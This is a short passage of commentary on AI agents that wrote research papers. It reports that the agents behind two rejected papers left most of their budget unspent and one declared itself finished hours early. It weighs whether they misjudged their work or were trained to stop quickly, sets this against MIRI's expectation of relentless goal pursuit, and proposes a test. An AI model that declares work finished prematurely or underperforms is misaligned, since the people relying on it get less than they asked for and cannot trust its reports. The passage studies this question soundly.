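The agents that wrote the two rejected papers left more than half of their budgets unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours early. MIRI expects more capable systems to pursue their goals relentlessly, which these agents do not appear to have done. But they may have misjudged how much better their papers could be, or training may have taught them to finish quickly. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could show an agent exactly which experiment would rescue its paper and see whether the agent runs it. Offering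 more time and money would not help, since the agents already had plenty of both.
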